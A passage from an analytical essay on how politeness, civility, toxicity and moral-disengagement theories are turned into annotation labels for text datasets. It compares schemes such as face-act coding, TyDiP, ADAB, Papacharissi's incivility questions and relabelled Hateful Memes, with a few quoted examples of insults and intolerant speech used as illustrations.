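The data were 296 online conversations from an earlier experiment, in which one paid participant tried to persuade another to give some of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. Two of the researchers labelled the conversations. They revised their instructions five times, trying them on three new conversations each time, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement between two annotators and, like alpha, corrects for chance. This agreement is very high for such an abstract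 scheme, but the two annotators had written the rules together. They assigned no face act to around 40% of the utterances, including greetings and small talk.

The labels were related to whether people donated. Refusals made up 12% of what non-donors said, compared with 4% for donors. The researchers also trained a model to estimate the chance of a donation after each utterance. The estimate tended to rise when the persuader made the request less of a burden and to fall when the persuader praised the charity.

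Predicting the labels was harder, and the best classifier had an average F1 of 0.60. Some of its mistakes came from following polite words, which Dutt and colleagues had hoped to avoid by labelling acts. People often refuse kindly, for instance by saying that they appreciate the information but will donate some other time. The classifier frequently labelled such refusals as compliments or as statements about the speaker's own preferences.

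In *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024) labelled 1,850 sentences from Wikipedia talk pages with the same eight acts. Kappa was 0.69 on 100 sentences that both annotators judged. Dutt and colleagues treat thanks and compliments as raising the hearer's positive face, but Soubki and colleagues follow Brown and Levinson, for whom thanks put the speaker in debt and a compliment imposes on the hearer. Their example is "You have a lovely smile", which can be badly received because the speaker assumes that the hearer wants the compliment. Although both teams cite the same book, "thank you" is labelled as a kindness to the hearer in one dataset and a burden on the speaker in the other, so anyone who merged the two would have to relabel one of them.

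Soubki and colleagues trained a language model on their labels. Its F1 was 0.80 for thanks and other admissions of debt and 0.73 for impositions, but only 0.14 for self-promotion and 0.04 for refusals and other assertions of freedom. They used it to label about 1.3 million sentences and compared the results with politeness scores from an existing model. The correlation with politeness was 0.31 for thanks and other debts, −0.11 for disagreement and 0.01 for impositions, so whether a sentence makes a demand barely predicts how polite it will sound. For example, one editor asked if there was "any reason why this category is named differently to the others", and another wrote, "Why request a second GA, 3 days after the first one failed?" (GA means "good article", a quality rating). Both questions oblige someone to answer, but the second is also a reproach.

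These correlations compare the outputs of two models, and errors in either could hide a closer relationship. The theory also gives a good reason to expect low correlations. As Soubki and colleagues describe it, a speaker has a goal, performs a face act to achieve it, and picks a strategy to soften the act, and the hearer then forms an impression. Face-act labels record an early step in this sequence, while the Stanford slider records the last one. Soubki and colleagues knew of no dataset that labelled the strategies in between, which the theory describes in the most detail.

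Using both kinds of label can still be worth the effort. Among editors who were not administrators, women scored as more polite than men on average (0.43 against 0.37), but among administrators the gap almost disappeared (0.35 against 0.34). The face acts help explain the overall difference, since women thanked people and admitted mistakes more often, and imposed less. The researchers note that these effects are small.

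### Starting from Arabic rhetoric

*ADAB* (Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues, 2026) starts from classical Arabic ideas of "gentle speech" and "the good word" instead of adapting an English-language scheme. It combines these ideas, which go back to the Quran and the traditions of the Prophet, with Lakoff's and Leech's principles to define 16 categories. Seven are polite, such as hospitality, congratulations and asking permission. Eight are impolite, including accusation, threat and demeaning sarcasm. The last category, prayer, can be either, because Arabic speakers use the same form of words to call for a blessing or a curse on someone.

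The annotators used the categories as a guide when choosing one of three labels. A text is polite if the writer makes an evident effort to show kindness to the reader or the public. It is neutral if the writer keeps to the basic norms of expression, and impolite if it contains attacks, contempt or needlessly harsh criticism. The line between polite and neutral is close to Watts's distinction between polite and politic behaviour. This line has a large effect on the dataset, in which 71% of the 10,000 texts are neutral, 19% polite and 10% impolite. The Stanford slider has no neutral category, so annotators have to place an ordinary request somewhere between the two ends.

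Two native speakers with doctorates in Arabic linguistics each labelled about 100 texts a day for nine months and met daily by video call to discuss the texts they had read differently. Kappa on a sample of 2,000 texts was 0.70, which is good agreement, but the two had trained together and the labels reflect their expert judgement rather than that of ordinary speakers.

The texts came in equal numbers from YouTube comments, tweets, reviews of the online shop Shein and reviews of a banking app. Partly to keep ideology separate from politeness, the researchers removed profanity, highly explicit insults, critical political content, references to public figures and unacceptable criticism of religious beliefs before labelling. But a codebook with categories for threats, verbal violence and sectarian attacks is of limited use without the clearest examples, and a classifier trained on the dataset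 will have had few examples of what moderators most need to find.

The best classifier used MARBERT, a language model trained on Arabic social media. It was right 91% of the time, compared with about 71% for always answering "neutral". Many of its mistakes were polite or impolite texts that it labelled neutral. In one, the writer exclaims "Glory be to God" and then says they cannot accept a certain person. Another is a plain announcement that a named sheikh will lead the next day's prayer for rain. The annotators labelled it polite, apparently because of its respectful titles. A face-act codebook would have no label for this courtesy, because the sheikh is neither the writer nor the reader.

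### What a label loses between languages

Brown and Levinson claim that people everywhere have face. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), they based their model on three unrelated languages, and *The argument*, the chapter that defines face, opens with assumptions about "all competent adult members of a society". Lim writes in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that this claim has drawn more dissent than any other part of the theory. Ide, for example, argued that politeness is often "discernment", meaning that speakers use the form the social setting requires. A Japanese speaker who uses an honorific to a superior may not be weighing a threat to face.

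Even if everyone has face, people protect it in different ways, and politeness labels depend on how they do it. Kumar and Jha (2021), in *Translating Politeness across Cultures*, cite research on the indirect question, a standard polite request in English. Speakers of Polish or Russian may take it for a genuine question, and a Thai hearer may get angry because it seems to cast doubt on their ability. Kumar and Jha also found that politeness was lost in translation from Hindi to English. The Hindi word "to" softens an awkward question, such as whether it hurts when someone presses on part of a patient's body. The English translation had no equivalent and sounded neutral.

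Srinivasan and Choi's *TyDIP* (2022) is the broadest test of how well politeness labels transfer. It applies the Stanford method to Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian, with 500 requests in each, all written by Wikipedia editors in that language. Three bilingual annotators scored each request, as well as some requests in English. On average, their scores correlated more closely in their own language (0.46) than in English (0.36). The difference was largest for Korean (0.60 against 0.34), and only the Tamil speakers agreed slightly better in English. Dataset builders who rely on second-language speakers can therefore expect noisier labels.

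Srinivasan and Choi then trained a multilingual model on the English Stanford data and tested it on the other nine languages, again using only the most and least polite requests. It was right 89% of the time in English and 81% on average in the others, ranging from 87% in Hindi to 67% in Russian. Translating the requests into English first did not improve the average. In six of the nine languages, the model fell at least 10 points short of the researchers' estimate of human accuracy. Still, 81% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so much of what makes an English request polite carries over to the other languages.

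However, the test may exaggerate how much. To find reliable annotators, the researchers gave candidates requests that a model trained on English had confidently rated very polite or very impolite, and turned away people whose scores differed too much from the model's. Researchers who knew the language checked the model's ratings in only four of the nine. Some of the people turned away may have been careless, but others may have had a different idea of politeness, which the study was meant to detect. Japanese is also missing, because the researchers could not recruit enough annotators.

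Some differences between the languages remained. Srinivasan and Choi translated the English markers automatically. "Please" was associated with higher politeness scores in every language except Spanish, and Korean and Tamil had more markers that departed from the overall pattern than the other languages did. Translation errors may explain some of these differences. In a separate test, the politeness model was worse at identifying formal sentences in English, French, Italian and Portuguese than a program that always gave the more common answer. Dataset builders working with languages that have formal and informal pronouns or verb endings should not use formality as a substitute for politeness.

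### Requests are not debates

The Stanford corpus and TyDiP contain only requests, which mostly threaten negative face. People who comment on the news rarely make requests of each other but often disagree, which threatens positive face. They soften disagreement with other devices, such as conceding a point first. A classifier that lost 11 points when moved from one site's requests to another's could well lose more on news comments.

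What counts as rude also depends on the kind of conversation. In *Politeness*, Watts transcribes a broadcast discussion in which a man is praising an education scheme when someone cuts in with "it's not". The man replies, "no let me finish". Watts writes that the interruption might seem impolite out of context, and that the man is quick to take advantage of this. Other listeners might hear an argument, in which people can expect interruptions. The Stanford annotators had to imagine each request as a co-worker's email, which fixed D and P at roughly the same values regardless of who had written the request and to whom. Commenters on a news site may be strangers or may have argued with each other many times, and friends sometimes insult each other for fun.

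Polite words also don't show what the writer intends. Kumar and Jha describe a father who phones his son, who has not called for months, and addresses him with the respectful Hindi forms used for a stranger. The father is being sarcastic, but a label based on the words alone would record respect.

A classifier trained on the Stanford corpus would probably give Paul's courteous reply to Maria a high score, because it would detect gratitude, the most polite marker on its list. Dutt and colleagues' annotators would record more, labelling his opening thanks as raising Maria's positive face and his defence of the clearance as threatening it. But neither scheme has a label for what he does to the people from the camp.

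## Turning civility theory into labels

Dataset builders can use civility theory to consider how a comment affects people outside the exchange. Communication scholars have written most of this theory, and they disagree over whether "incivility" means rudeness or an attack on democratic norms. This disagreement carries over into the labels, so two datasets can use the "incivility" label for quite different comments.

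### Good manners and democratic norms

In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) argued that scholars who used "civility" and "politeness" interchangeably overlooked the value of heated argument. Good manners can make a political discussion worse. In research she cites, people who were polite to each other kept to safe topics, hedged their opinions and pretended to agree. She therefore treated politeness as etiquette and civility as respect for "the collective traditions of democracy", so cutting in front of another driver is impolite but not uncivil.

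To turn this idea into labels, she had two trained coders answer three yes-or-no questions about each message:

1. Does the writer threaten democracy, for example by proposing to overthrow a democratic government by force?
2. Does the writer assign a stereotype by attaching a group label to someone, whether a mild one such as "liberal" or a slur?
3. Does the writer threaten other people's rights, such as their freedom to speak?

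A message was labeled uncivil if coders answered "yes" to any one of the questions. For impoliteness, Papacharissi took a separate list from Kathleen Hall Jamieson's studies of manners in the US House of Representatives. It covers name-calling ("crackpot"), aspersions ("reckless"), synonyms for "liar", hyperbole ("heinous"), refusals to cooperate, pejorative words for how someone speaks, and vulgarity. The coders also counted sarcasm and writing in capitals. One instance of any of these made a message impolite.

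The messages came from ten political newsgroups on Usenet, an early system of online discussion boards. Papacharissi reports that 38 of the 268 messages were uncivil, 59 were impolite and 80 were one or both. The other numbers in this table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Impolite | Polite | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncivil | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| Civil | 42 | 188 | 230 |
| Total | 59 | 209 | 268 |

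If a moderator used a program that detected rudeness perfectly to find incivility, it would miss 21 of the 38 uncivil messages, and 42 of the 59 messages it flagged would be civil, giving an F1 of 0.35. Impolite messages were still more likely to be uncivil than polite ones (29% compared with 10%). But a real program would have trouble detecting even the rudeness, because two-thirds of the impolite messages contained sarcasm, capitals or a snappy tone, while only 14 contained vulgarity and 13 name-calling.

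One of the polite but uncivil messages was a long white-supremacist manifesto called the "New Albany Declaration". Its author attacked ethnic groups, democratic government and other people's rights without using a rude word. Two people replied to oppose it, one politely and one angrily. A detector that identified rudeness perfectly would miss the manifesto and flag the angry reply.

Papacharissi also noticed that people often apologised for being impolite but never took back an uncivil remark. She concluded that rudeness is usually spontaneous and that incivility comes from firmly held beliefs. This is plausible, but 38 messages are little evidence for it. Her agreement index of 0.91 for incivility also overstates how well her coders agreed, because it assumes that "civil" and "uncivil" are equally likely answers, when about six messages in seven were civil. If both coders had labelled one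 message in seven "uncivil", Cohen's kappa would have been about 0.65.

### Is "liberal" a stereotype?

The second question is hard to apply to comments on the news because, on a literal reading, almost any comment that names a political group is uncivil, even one from a reader who agrees with that group. For example, "The liberals on the council voted against clearing the camp" is uncivil because it attaches a group label to several people.

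Papacharissi's coders can't have read the question that way. They separated "antagonistic" stereotypes, which were clearly meant to offend, from "neutral" ones, which only helped to make an argument. Among 268 messages about politics, 51 of them from a group about the Republican Party, they recorded 27 messages with antagonistic stereotypes and only one with a neutral stereotype. Papacharissi's example of neutral stereotyping comes from a man who was tired of complaints about petrol prices and called the other participants "SUV driving spoiled rotten consumers", which isn't neutral. The coders also seem not to have labelled the many ordinary uses of "liberal" and "conservative" that one would expect in such groups.

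This barely affects the results, because dropping the neutral category would remove at most one uncivil message. It matters more to anyone who reuses the question, because new annotators would have only the written rule, without whatever understanding the first two coders had reached, and would probably flag far more messages. Under a better rule, annotators would check whether the writer uses the label to dismiss someone, as in "You only say that because you're a liberal." They can judge this from the text without guessing whether the writer meant to offend.

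### Incivility, then intolerance

The best-known later scheme reversed Papacharissi's use of the word. *Online and uncivil?* (Coe, Kenski and Rains, 2014) studied reader comments on the website of the *Arizona Daily Star*, a Tucson newspaper. According to the University of Utah's *Are You Guilty of Posting Rude Comments to Online News Sites?* (2014), the study tracked six kinds of uncivil language in more than 6,400 comments and found at least one kind in more than a fifth of them. Name-calling was the most common. The other kinds included aspersions, accusations of lying, profanity and pejorative remarks about how someone speaks.

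This is close to Papacharissi's list for *impoliteness*, so the Arizona figure is better compared with her 22% for impolite messages than with her 14% for uncivil ones. The manifesto would probably count as civil under the Arizona scheme. The scheme does let annotators point to the word or phrase that justifies each label, which is much harder with a threat to democracy. Uncivil commenters in the Arizona study were also no less likely than civil ones to back up their claims with evidence, which supports Papacharissi's defence of heated argument.

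In 2017 the communication scholar Ashley Muddiman proposed keeping both meanings and distinguishing them by level. Personal-level incivility, such as an insult, breaks the norms of good manners, while public-level incivility breaks the norms of the political process, as when a politician spreads misinformation or refuses on principle to work with the other party. People in her experiments found personal-level incivility more uncivil. Dataset builders who ask crowd workers whether a comment is "uncivil", without further instructions, can therefore expect labels for rudeness.

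Patrícia Rossini uses "incivility" for matters of tone and "intolerance" for attacks on people's rights, on their identities or on pluralism, the principle that groups with different values can all take part in public life. She found that incivility often appears in productive political discussion. Her terms keep the everyday meaning of "incivility", so annotators can label swearing as uncivil, as they would expect to.

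### Labelling memes for tone and content

*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applied Rossini's distinction to the Hateful Memes dataset, a collection of about 10,000 captioned images that developers use to test hate-detection software. Each meme originally had one label, "hateful" or "not hateful". The researchers gave two new labels to each of 2,030 randomly sampled memes. A meme is uncivil if its tone is rude, disrespectful or dismissive, or if it expresses an opinion with unusual intensity. It is intolerant if its content threatens democracy and pluralism, which includes stereotyping "in order to disqualify others and groups". Because the stereotyping must have this purpose, a plain mention of "the liberals" no longer counts.

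The table shows how three invented comments about the park would fare under the different schemes.

| Comment | Papacharissi | Coe, Kenski and Rains | Herrmann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bullshit. Those tents were people's homes." | Civil, impolite | Uncivil | Uncivil, tolerant |
| "With respect, people with no address should not speak at council meetings." | Uncivil, polite | Civil | Civil, intolerant |
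| "The liberals on the council voted against clearing the camp." | Uncivil, if read literally | Civil | Civil, tolerant |

Annotators had to choose a specific type whenever they found either quality. Incivility has three types: vulgarity, attacks on people, and aspersions against groups or institutions. Intolerance has nine:

- threats to individual rights
- intolerance of political positions
- racism
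- social or economic intolerance
- gender and sexual intolerance
- religious intolerance
- offensive stereotyping
- violent threats
- ableism

Two experts and one trained non-expert labelled all the memes. They then met to align their interpretations and revisited the memes on which the experts had disagreed. Kappa between the experts was 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but only 0.37 to 0.42 between either expert and the non-expert. The second round may have raised the experts' figures. The final label was the majority vote. Since the experts agreed on about nine memes in ten, the non-expert's vote rarely decided the label, and the labels mostly reflect how two people who know the theory read the memes.

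Half of the memes were both civil and tolerant, and 31% were both uncivil and intolerant. Another 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. This suggests that tone and content are separate qualities, although they usually went together in these memes.

The new labels also show what the old one measured. "Hateful" matched "intolerant" for 89% of the memes and "uncivil" for 80%, so it mainly recorded content, but it recorded some kinds of content much better than others. More than 90% of the memes with racism, religious intolerance or gender intolerance had been labelled hateful, compared with 35% of those with political intolerance, which treats opponents as illegitimate or calls for their elimination. The rate for the whole sample was also 35%, so political intolerance made no difference to the old label. The annotators were following their instructions, because the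 dataset's definition of hate lists characteristics such as race, religion and disability but not political views. A platform that trained its software on their labels would still let through much of what civility theorists worry about.

Herrmann and colleagues then trained two open models that can read images, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on the old and new labels.

| Model | Trained to find | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
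| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful memes | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant memes | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful memes | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant memes | 36% | 9% |

With the new labels, both models missed far fewer intolerant memes but raised more false alarms. GPT-5.1, which received instructions but no training on the memes, missed 16% of the intolerant ones and wrongly flagged 21% of the others.

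The researchers conclude that training on the old and new labels together works best. With all three labels, Qwen's accuracy on intolerance rose from 76% to 81%, or about 20 more correct answers on a test set of 407 memes. However, they also trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged its accuracy on a separate set. In that test, Qwen did worse on intolerance with all three labels (69%) than with the two new ones (76%), partly because more of its answers were unusable. The evidence that extra labels make a model more accurate is therefore weak. The main reason to use them is that they let a platform choose what to moderate, such as removing intolerant memes and leaving rude ones alone.

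### How much intolerance is polite?

Of the uncivil messages in Papacharissi's newsgroups, 55% were polite, but only about 16% of the intolerant memes were civil in tone. Different definitions explain some of this gap, and so does the kind of text. It is harder to sound reasonable in the few words of a meme than in a manifesto.

Politicians also have reason to sound reasonable. Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan (2025), in *The Enemy from Within*, labelled 10,410 Hebrew sentences from Israeli parliamentary speeches, politicians' Facebook posts and news articles for "political delegitimization", which means attacking an opponent's right to take part in politics rather than criticising a policy. They found it in 1,812 sentences. One of the researchers checked 642 of these, all from Facebook or the news, for mockery, swearing and insults, and found them in only 157. About three-quarters of those checked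 therefore lacked the wording that a rudeness detector is built to find. In one example, a speaker concedes that opponents "may be part of us" before accusing them of destroying the country from within.

Their scheme also shows a weakness in Papacharissi's lists. One of their examples calls for a politician to be investigated for betraying the state, which they count as denying him a legitimate place in politics. Papacharissi lists "traitor" under name-calling and "un-American" under aspersions, so a message containing either word is only impolite unless it also meets one of her three conditions for incivility. But calling people traitors can exclude them from a debate just as saying they have no right to speak can. Dataset builders who take a list of rude words from one study and a definition of incivility from another should check whether any of the words also meet the definition.

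### Toxicity as a stand-in for incivility

Few researchers can afford to have people apply these codebooks to millions of comments, so many use a toxicity score instead. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a common practice". The score usually comes from Perspective API or Detoxify, an open model trained on the Civil Comments labels. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, and doesn't mention rights, democracy or groups. This definition is closest to incivility in the Arizona sense and leaves out most of what Papacharissi meant by the term.

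Wang and colleagues used Detoxify to score the toxicity of comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. After the release of ChatGPT, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, while average toxicity fell. The researchers conclude that exchanges became more civil. This fairly describes the tone, and a second measure, based on how closely a comment's words resemble "hate", also fell. But chatbots write politely by default, so someone who asks one to draft an intolerant comment may well get a courteous version. Toxicity scores would fall in that case too, and neither measure distinguishes politely worded intolerance from civility.

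Researchers can also use a toxicity score to choose which comments to study. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, studied people who cross party lines to attack the other side. They collected 1.85 million comments posted after the 2024 debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then kept only the 10% with the highest Perspective scores (0.578 or more), and only from users with at least three such comments. They cite both Papacharissi and Rossini, but this filter would have excluded anyone who politely told the other side that it had no right to vote.

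Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested whether Perspective's toxicity scores could stand in for human ratings of incivility. They used February 2019 transcripts of the US television programmes *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. Pairs of student raters scored 219 passages of about 200 words on four scales, from polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome and calm to agitated. The correlation between their average scores and Perspective's was 0.51.

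For whole programmes it was only 0.29. The raters found *Hannity* the least civil and *NewsHour* the most civil, but Perspective rated *NewsHour* less civil than the Maddow show because it missed sarcasm, which was common on MSNBC. The raters gave one sarcastic passage 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.12 out of 1. Perspective also gave higher scores to passages containing ordinary news words, including, again, the names of groups. It did poorly even though the four scales measure tone, the part of incivility closest to its own definition. Jigsaw has changed the model since then, so the exact figures are out of date.

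The test bears on a defence that researchers still use. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) uses Perspective to compare conservative posts on Truth Social and Reddit. It acknowledges that the scores are biased, but argues that comparisons remain valid because the same classifier scored every platform, so the bias "is shared across platforms". This holds only if people on each platform write in ways that lead to the same errors. The errors differed between television programmes because one programme's hosts were sarcastic and another's spent more time reading the news.

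Changes in Perspective scores over time are also hard to interpret, because they might come from changes to the software. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, studied 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. They declined to use Perspective for trends because Jigsaw had retrained it without saying so and because it covered only some of the languages. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 rate hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous language from 0 to 3, checked the ratings against human coders, and kept the word "toxicity" for Perspective's scores. On their measure, the share of severely uncivil tweets rose from 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2022. Perspective's scores supported two of their other results, that populist parties were less civil than others and governing parties more civil. Toxicity scores can therefore substitute for a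 measure of incivility in some comparisons, but researchers have to measure incivility separately to find out which ones.

They will soon be unable to use Perspective. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. Detoxify will still be available, so the habit may well continue.

### What a toxicity label leaves out

*Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) shows which kinds of incivility a toxicity label misses among software developers, who argue differently from news readers. The study covers 202 discussions that had turned toxic on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss faults in it. In these discussions, 1,025 comments had at least one uncivil feature, such as mockery or impatience. GPT-4o judged whether each of these comments was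 toxic, using a definition almost identical to Perspective's, and two of the researchers checked the ones it called toxic. Fewer than half of the uncivil comments (47%) were labelled toxic.

| Uncivil feature | Comments | Labelled toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity attacks and name-calling | 26 | 85% |
| Vulgarity | 60 | 78% |
| Insults | 164 | 77% |
| Entitlement | 74 | 65% |
| Irony | 47 | 46% |
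| Bitter frustration | 368 | 31% |
| Impatience | 158 | 18% |

Some comments without the label may still have been toxic, because the researchers checked only GPT-4o's positive answers. Even so, the differences are large. A researcher who used toxicity to measure incivility on GitHub would catch most of the insults but miss most of the frustration, which was the most common feature.

That loss could be serious for a moderator. In 127 of the discussions, the conversation went wrong at an uncivil comment, usually about two comments before the first toxic one. Bitter frustration appeared in 45% of these uncivil comments and impatience in 18%. Most frustrated comments are harmless, so deleting them all would be a mistake, but a moderator who wants to step in early needs to see them.

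The study uses "incivility" in yet another sense, which includes impatience. Its example of impatience, "Issue not fixed in 30 days? Must be gone!", would be civil by Papacharissi's standard and perhaps by the Arizona one too.

### Who pays for a civility rule?

Some scholars object to civility rules altogether, because the people who write them usually have more power than the people who break them. Sindorf (2013) studied a newspaper in Greeley, Colorado, that closed its online comment section because of the tone. The comments were often rude and insulting, but she thinks they served a democratic purpose that the newspaper had no commercial reason to protect. She argues that a demand for civility can "stifle dissent and reinforce existing arrangements of power". Someone with a grievance is more likely to be angry than someone content with how things are, and may never have learned the measured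 style that moderators reward. Classifiers add to the burden on people with less power when they mistake dialect or reclaimed insults for abuse.

Sindorf draws on the political theorist Lynn Sanders and the communication scholar Karen Tracy. Sanders held that demanding mutual respect favours people who already dominate a discussion. Tracy proposed making room for "reasonable hostility", by which she meant anger about what someone has done, in proportion to the wrong, that "most people would judge reasonable". Dana's outburst about the tents would probably qualify. But under this test the majority decides, and a minority's anger often seems unreasonable to people who have never suffered the same wrong.

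Papacharissi's distinction, which Sindorf herself uses, answers much of this objection, because a site that acts only on threats to democracy and to people's rights can leave angry dissent alone. Closing a comment section silences everyone, but hostility in a section without rules can also drive out the people with the least reason to feel welcome. Imran and colleagues cite a 2017 GitHub survey in which half of developers had encountered negative interactions and 21% said such experiences had made them stop contributing.

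The survey also counts against Papacharissi's tolerance of bad manners, because its "negative interactions" did not have to involve an attack on rights or groups. If ordinary rudeness is enough to make people leave, it has consequences for democracy. We also can't tell who is to blame from who has power. In the GitHub study, outsiders started 76% of the discussions that turned toxic, often because something didn't work, but people with an official role in the project wrote 42.5% of the first toxic comments. One of the study's examples of an uncivil comment is a threat to block anyone who keeps replying, which only someone in charge can carry out.

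The problem of power remains even when labels separate intolerance from rudeness, because dataset builders still have to decide whose dignity the intolerance label protects. Suppose Ruth, who lost her tent in the clearance, joins Maria's thread and writes, "You rich people don't care if we freeze." Papacharissi's coders would probably have called this an antagonistic stereotype. In Herrmann and colleagues' codebook, it could count as social or economic intolerance, which includes stereotypes about people with high or low incomes. Neither scheme would flag Paul's courteous defence of the clearance.

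The same codebook is less even-handed about race and gender. It defines racism as speech against racial minorities, and gender intolerance as speech against women and LGBTQ+ people. A dataset builder could limit the economic category in the same way, to speech against people who are poor or have little schooling. Ruth's comment would then not count as intolerant, but neither would a serious call to take the vote away from the rich, unless annotators flagged it as a threat to rights.

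## Turning moral justification of harm into labels

Paul's comment is courteous, but it presents the loss of people's shelter as a kindness to them, and neither politeness nor civility labels record this. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement deals with this kind of reasoning, and some dataset builders have tried to turn the theory into labels. This is difficult because the theory describes what goes on in a person's mind, and only part of that shows in the wording.

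### Eight ways to avoid self-blame

Many people hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. Bandura explains in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) that they can escape this self-condemnation by changing how they see the act, their own responsibility, the effects or the victims. He divides these four changes into eight mechanisms. For *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996), Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with four statements for each mechanism and asked 799 schoolchildren near Rome how much they agreed with each one. The table gives one statement for each mechanism.

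| What changes | Mechanism | How it works | Statement in the questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The act | Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose | "It is alright to fight to protect your friends." |
| The act | Euphemistic labelling | The harm gets a harmless name | "Taking someone's bicycle without their permission is just 'borrowing it.'" |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | Something else is worse | "It is okay to insult a classmate because beating him/her is worse." |
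| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | Other people ordered it or pushed for it | "Kids cannot be blamed for misbehaving if their friends pressured them to do it." |
| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Everyone did it, so nobody in particular did | A gang member "should not be blamed for the trouble the gang causes." |
| The effects | Distortion of consequences | The harm was small or never happened | "Teasing someone does not really hurt them." |
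| The victims | Dehumanisation | The victims are less than human | "Some people deserve to be treated like animals." |
| The victims | Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | "Kids who get mistreated usually do things that deserve it." |

Adults use the same mechanisms in more polished language. Bandura's examples include government agencies that called a dismissal a "career alternative enhancement" and soldiers who call dead civilians "collateral damage". He considers the first three mechanisms in the table, as a group, the most powerful because they can remove guilt about a harmful act and also make people proud of it. Paul uses at least two of the eight mechanisms. He uses moral justification when he calls the clearance the best thing for "those people", and he plays down the consequences when he mentions "a few lost tents". Some readers would also call "clearing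 the camp" a euphemism.

The eight mechanisms may not work as eight separate labels. Bandura and colleagues used factor analysis to look for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found one group instead of eight. They therefore added up each child's answers to get a single score. Children with high scores were less prosocial and anticipated less guilt. The mechanisms may still be distinct, since a child who accepts one excuse may readily accept others. But the questionnaire provides no evidence that annotators could tell them apart.

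### A mental process and its wording

Bandura writes that people do not usually do harm until they have "justified to themselves" that it is moral. To confirm this, an observer would have to know that the person had a standard forbidding the act and would otherwise have felt guilty, and a comment shows neither. A press officer can write "collateral damage" without believing in the phrase, and someone who never objected to bombing civilians does not need to justify it to themselves. Other people may justify harm to themselves without writing anything about it.

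The wording also doesn't show whether a justification is bad. In the questionnaire, children score higher for moral disengagement if they agree that bad living conditions excuse aggressive behaviour, but a youth worker might write the same thing out of compassion. Bandura notes that people devised the principles of just war to specify when force is morally justified. He adds that people are so good at justifying violence that they can make any kind of cruelty look moral. If the codebook tells them to, annotators can record that a writer justifies a harm without deciding whether the writer is right.

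Some researchers avoid these problems by controlling the facts. *PRISON* (2025), which tests language models in crime scenarios, counts a suspect's statement as moral disengagement if the suspect bears the main responsibility for the crime, the statement makes someone else seem more to blame, and the suspect intends to escape responsibility. People who set up the scenario can settle the first condition in advance, but annotators of online comments rarely know who did what, let alone what a commenter intended.

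Commenters also tend to write about harm that somebody else did. Paul, for example, didn't clear the camp. The theory still applies to him because Bandura and colleagues extend it to how people view other people's cruelty. They also warn that whole societies can use these mechanisms to support inhumane policies.

### Drawing a graph of a "blessed raid"

*Toward Transformer-Based NLP for Extracting Psychosocial Indicators of Moral Disengagement* (Friedman, Magnusson and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 378 examples based on Bandura's theory. The examples come from tweets about ISIS, a forum for incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate), two existing collections of posts, and news quotes whose language a mass shooter in El Paso had echoed in his manifesto. Three cognitive scientists picked the examples by hand, so the dataset can't show how common the language of moral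 disengagement is.

The annotators turned each example into a graph that records who did what to whom. They first marked spans of text as characters (people, groups, places or ideologies), harmful events, or qualifiers such as a time or place. They then linked the spans to show which character caused an event, which one it affected, and what each qualifier referred to. Finally, two of the cognitive scientists labeled each character or event with whichever of six attributes applied.

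One of the researchers' examples is "Breaking: blessed raid by Mujahadeen against Russian army in #syria", which they combined from three real posts to protect the writers' privacy. A model that they trained on the annotators' graphs labelled it like this:

| Span | Type | Attributes | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "blessed raid" | Event | Violent, justified | |
| "Mujahadeen" | Character | Responsible, justified | Caused the raid |
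| "Russian army" | Character | Harmed | Target of the raid |
| "in #syria" | Qualifier | | Location of the raid |

Without the word "blessed", the post would read like a news alert, and an annotator would have no reason to choose "justified". The attributes also change meaning in combination, so "responsible" implies blame when paired with "condemned" but credit when paired with "justified", as it is for the fighters.

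Other combinations are harder to interpret. In "Foids have basically destroyed my life", adapted from the incel forum, the model marked the writer as harmed and women as responsible, condemned and dehumanised ("foid" is slang that portrays women as machines). Friedman and colleagues read this as self-victimisation, which can make revenge seem fair. But apart from the slur, Ruth's "You rich people don't care if we freeze" would get much the same graph, with "we" harmed and rich people condemned and responsible. The "harmed" attribute records whom the writer presents as a victim, so it can't distinguish Ruth, who really did lose her tent, from someone with an imaginary grievance.

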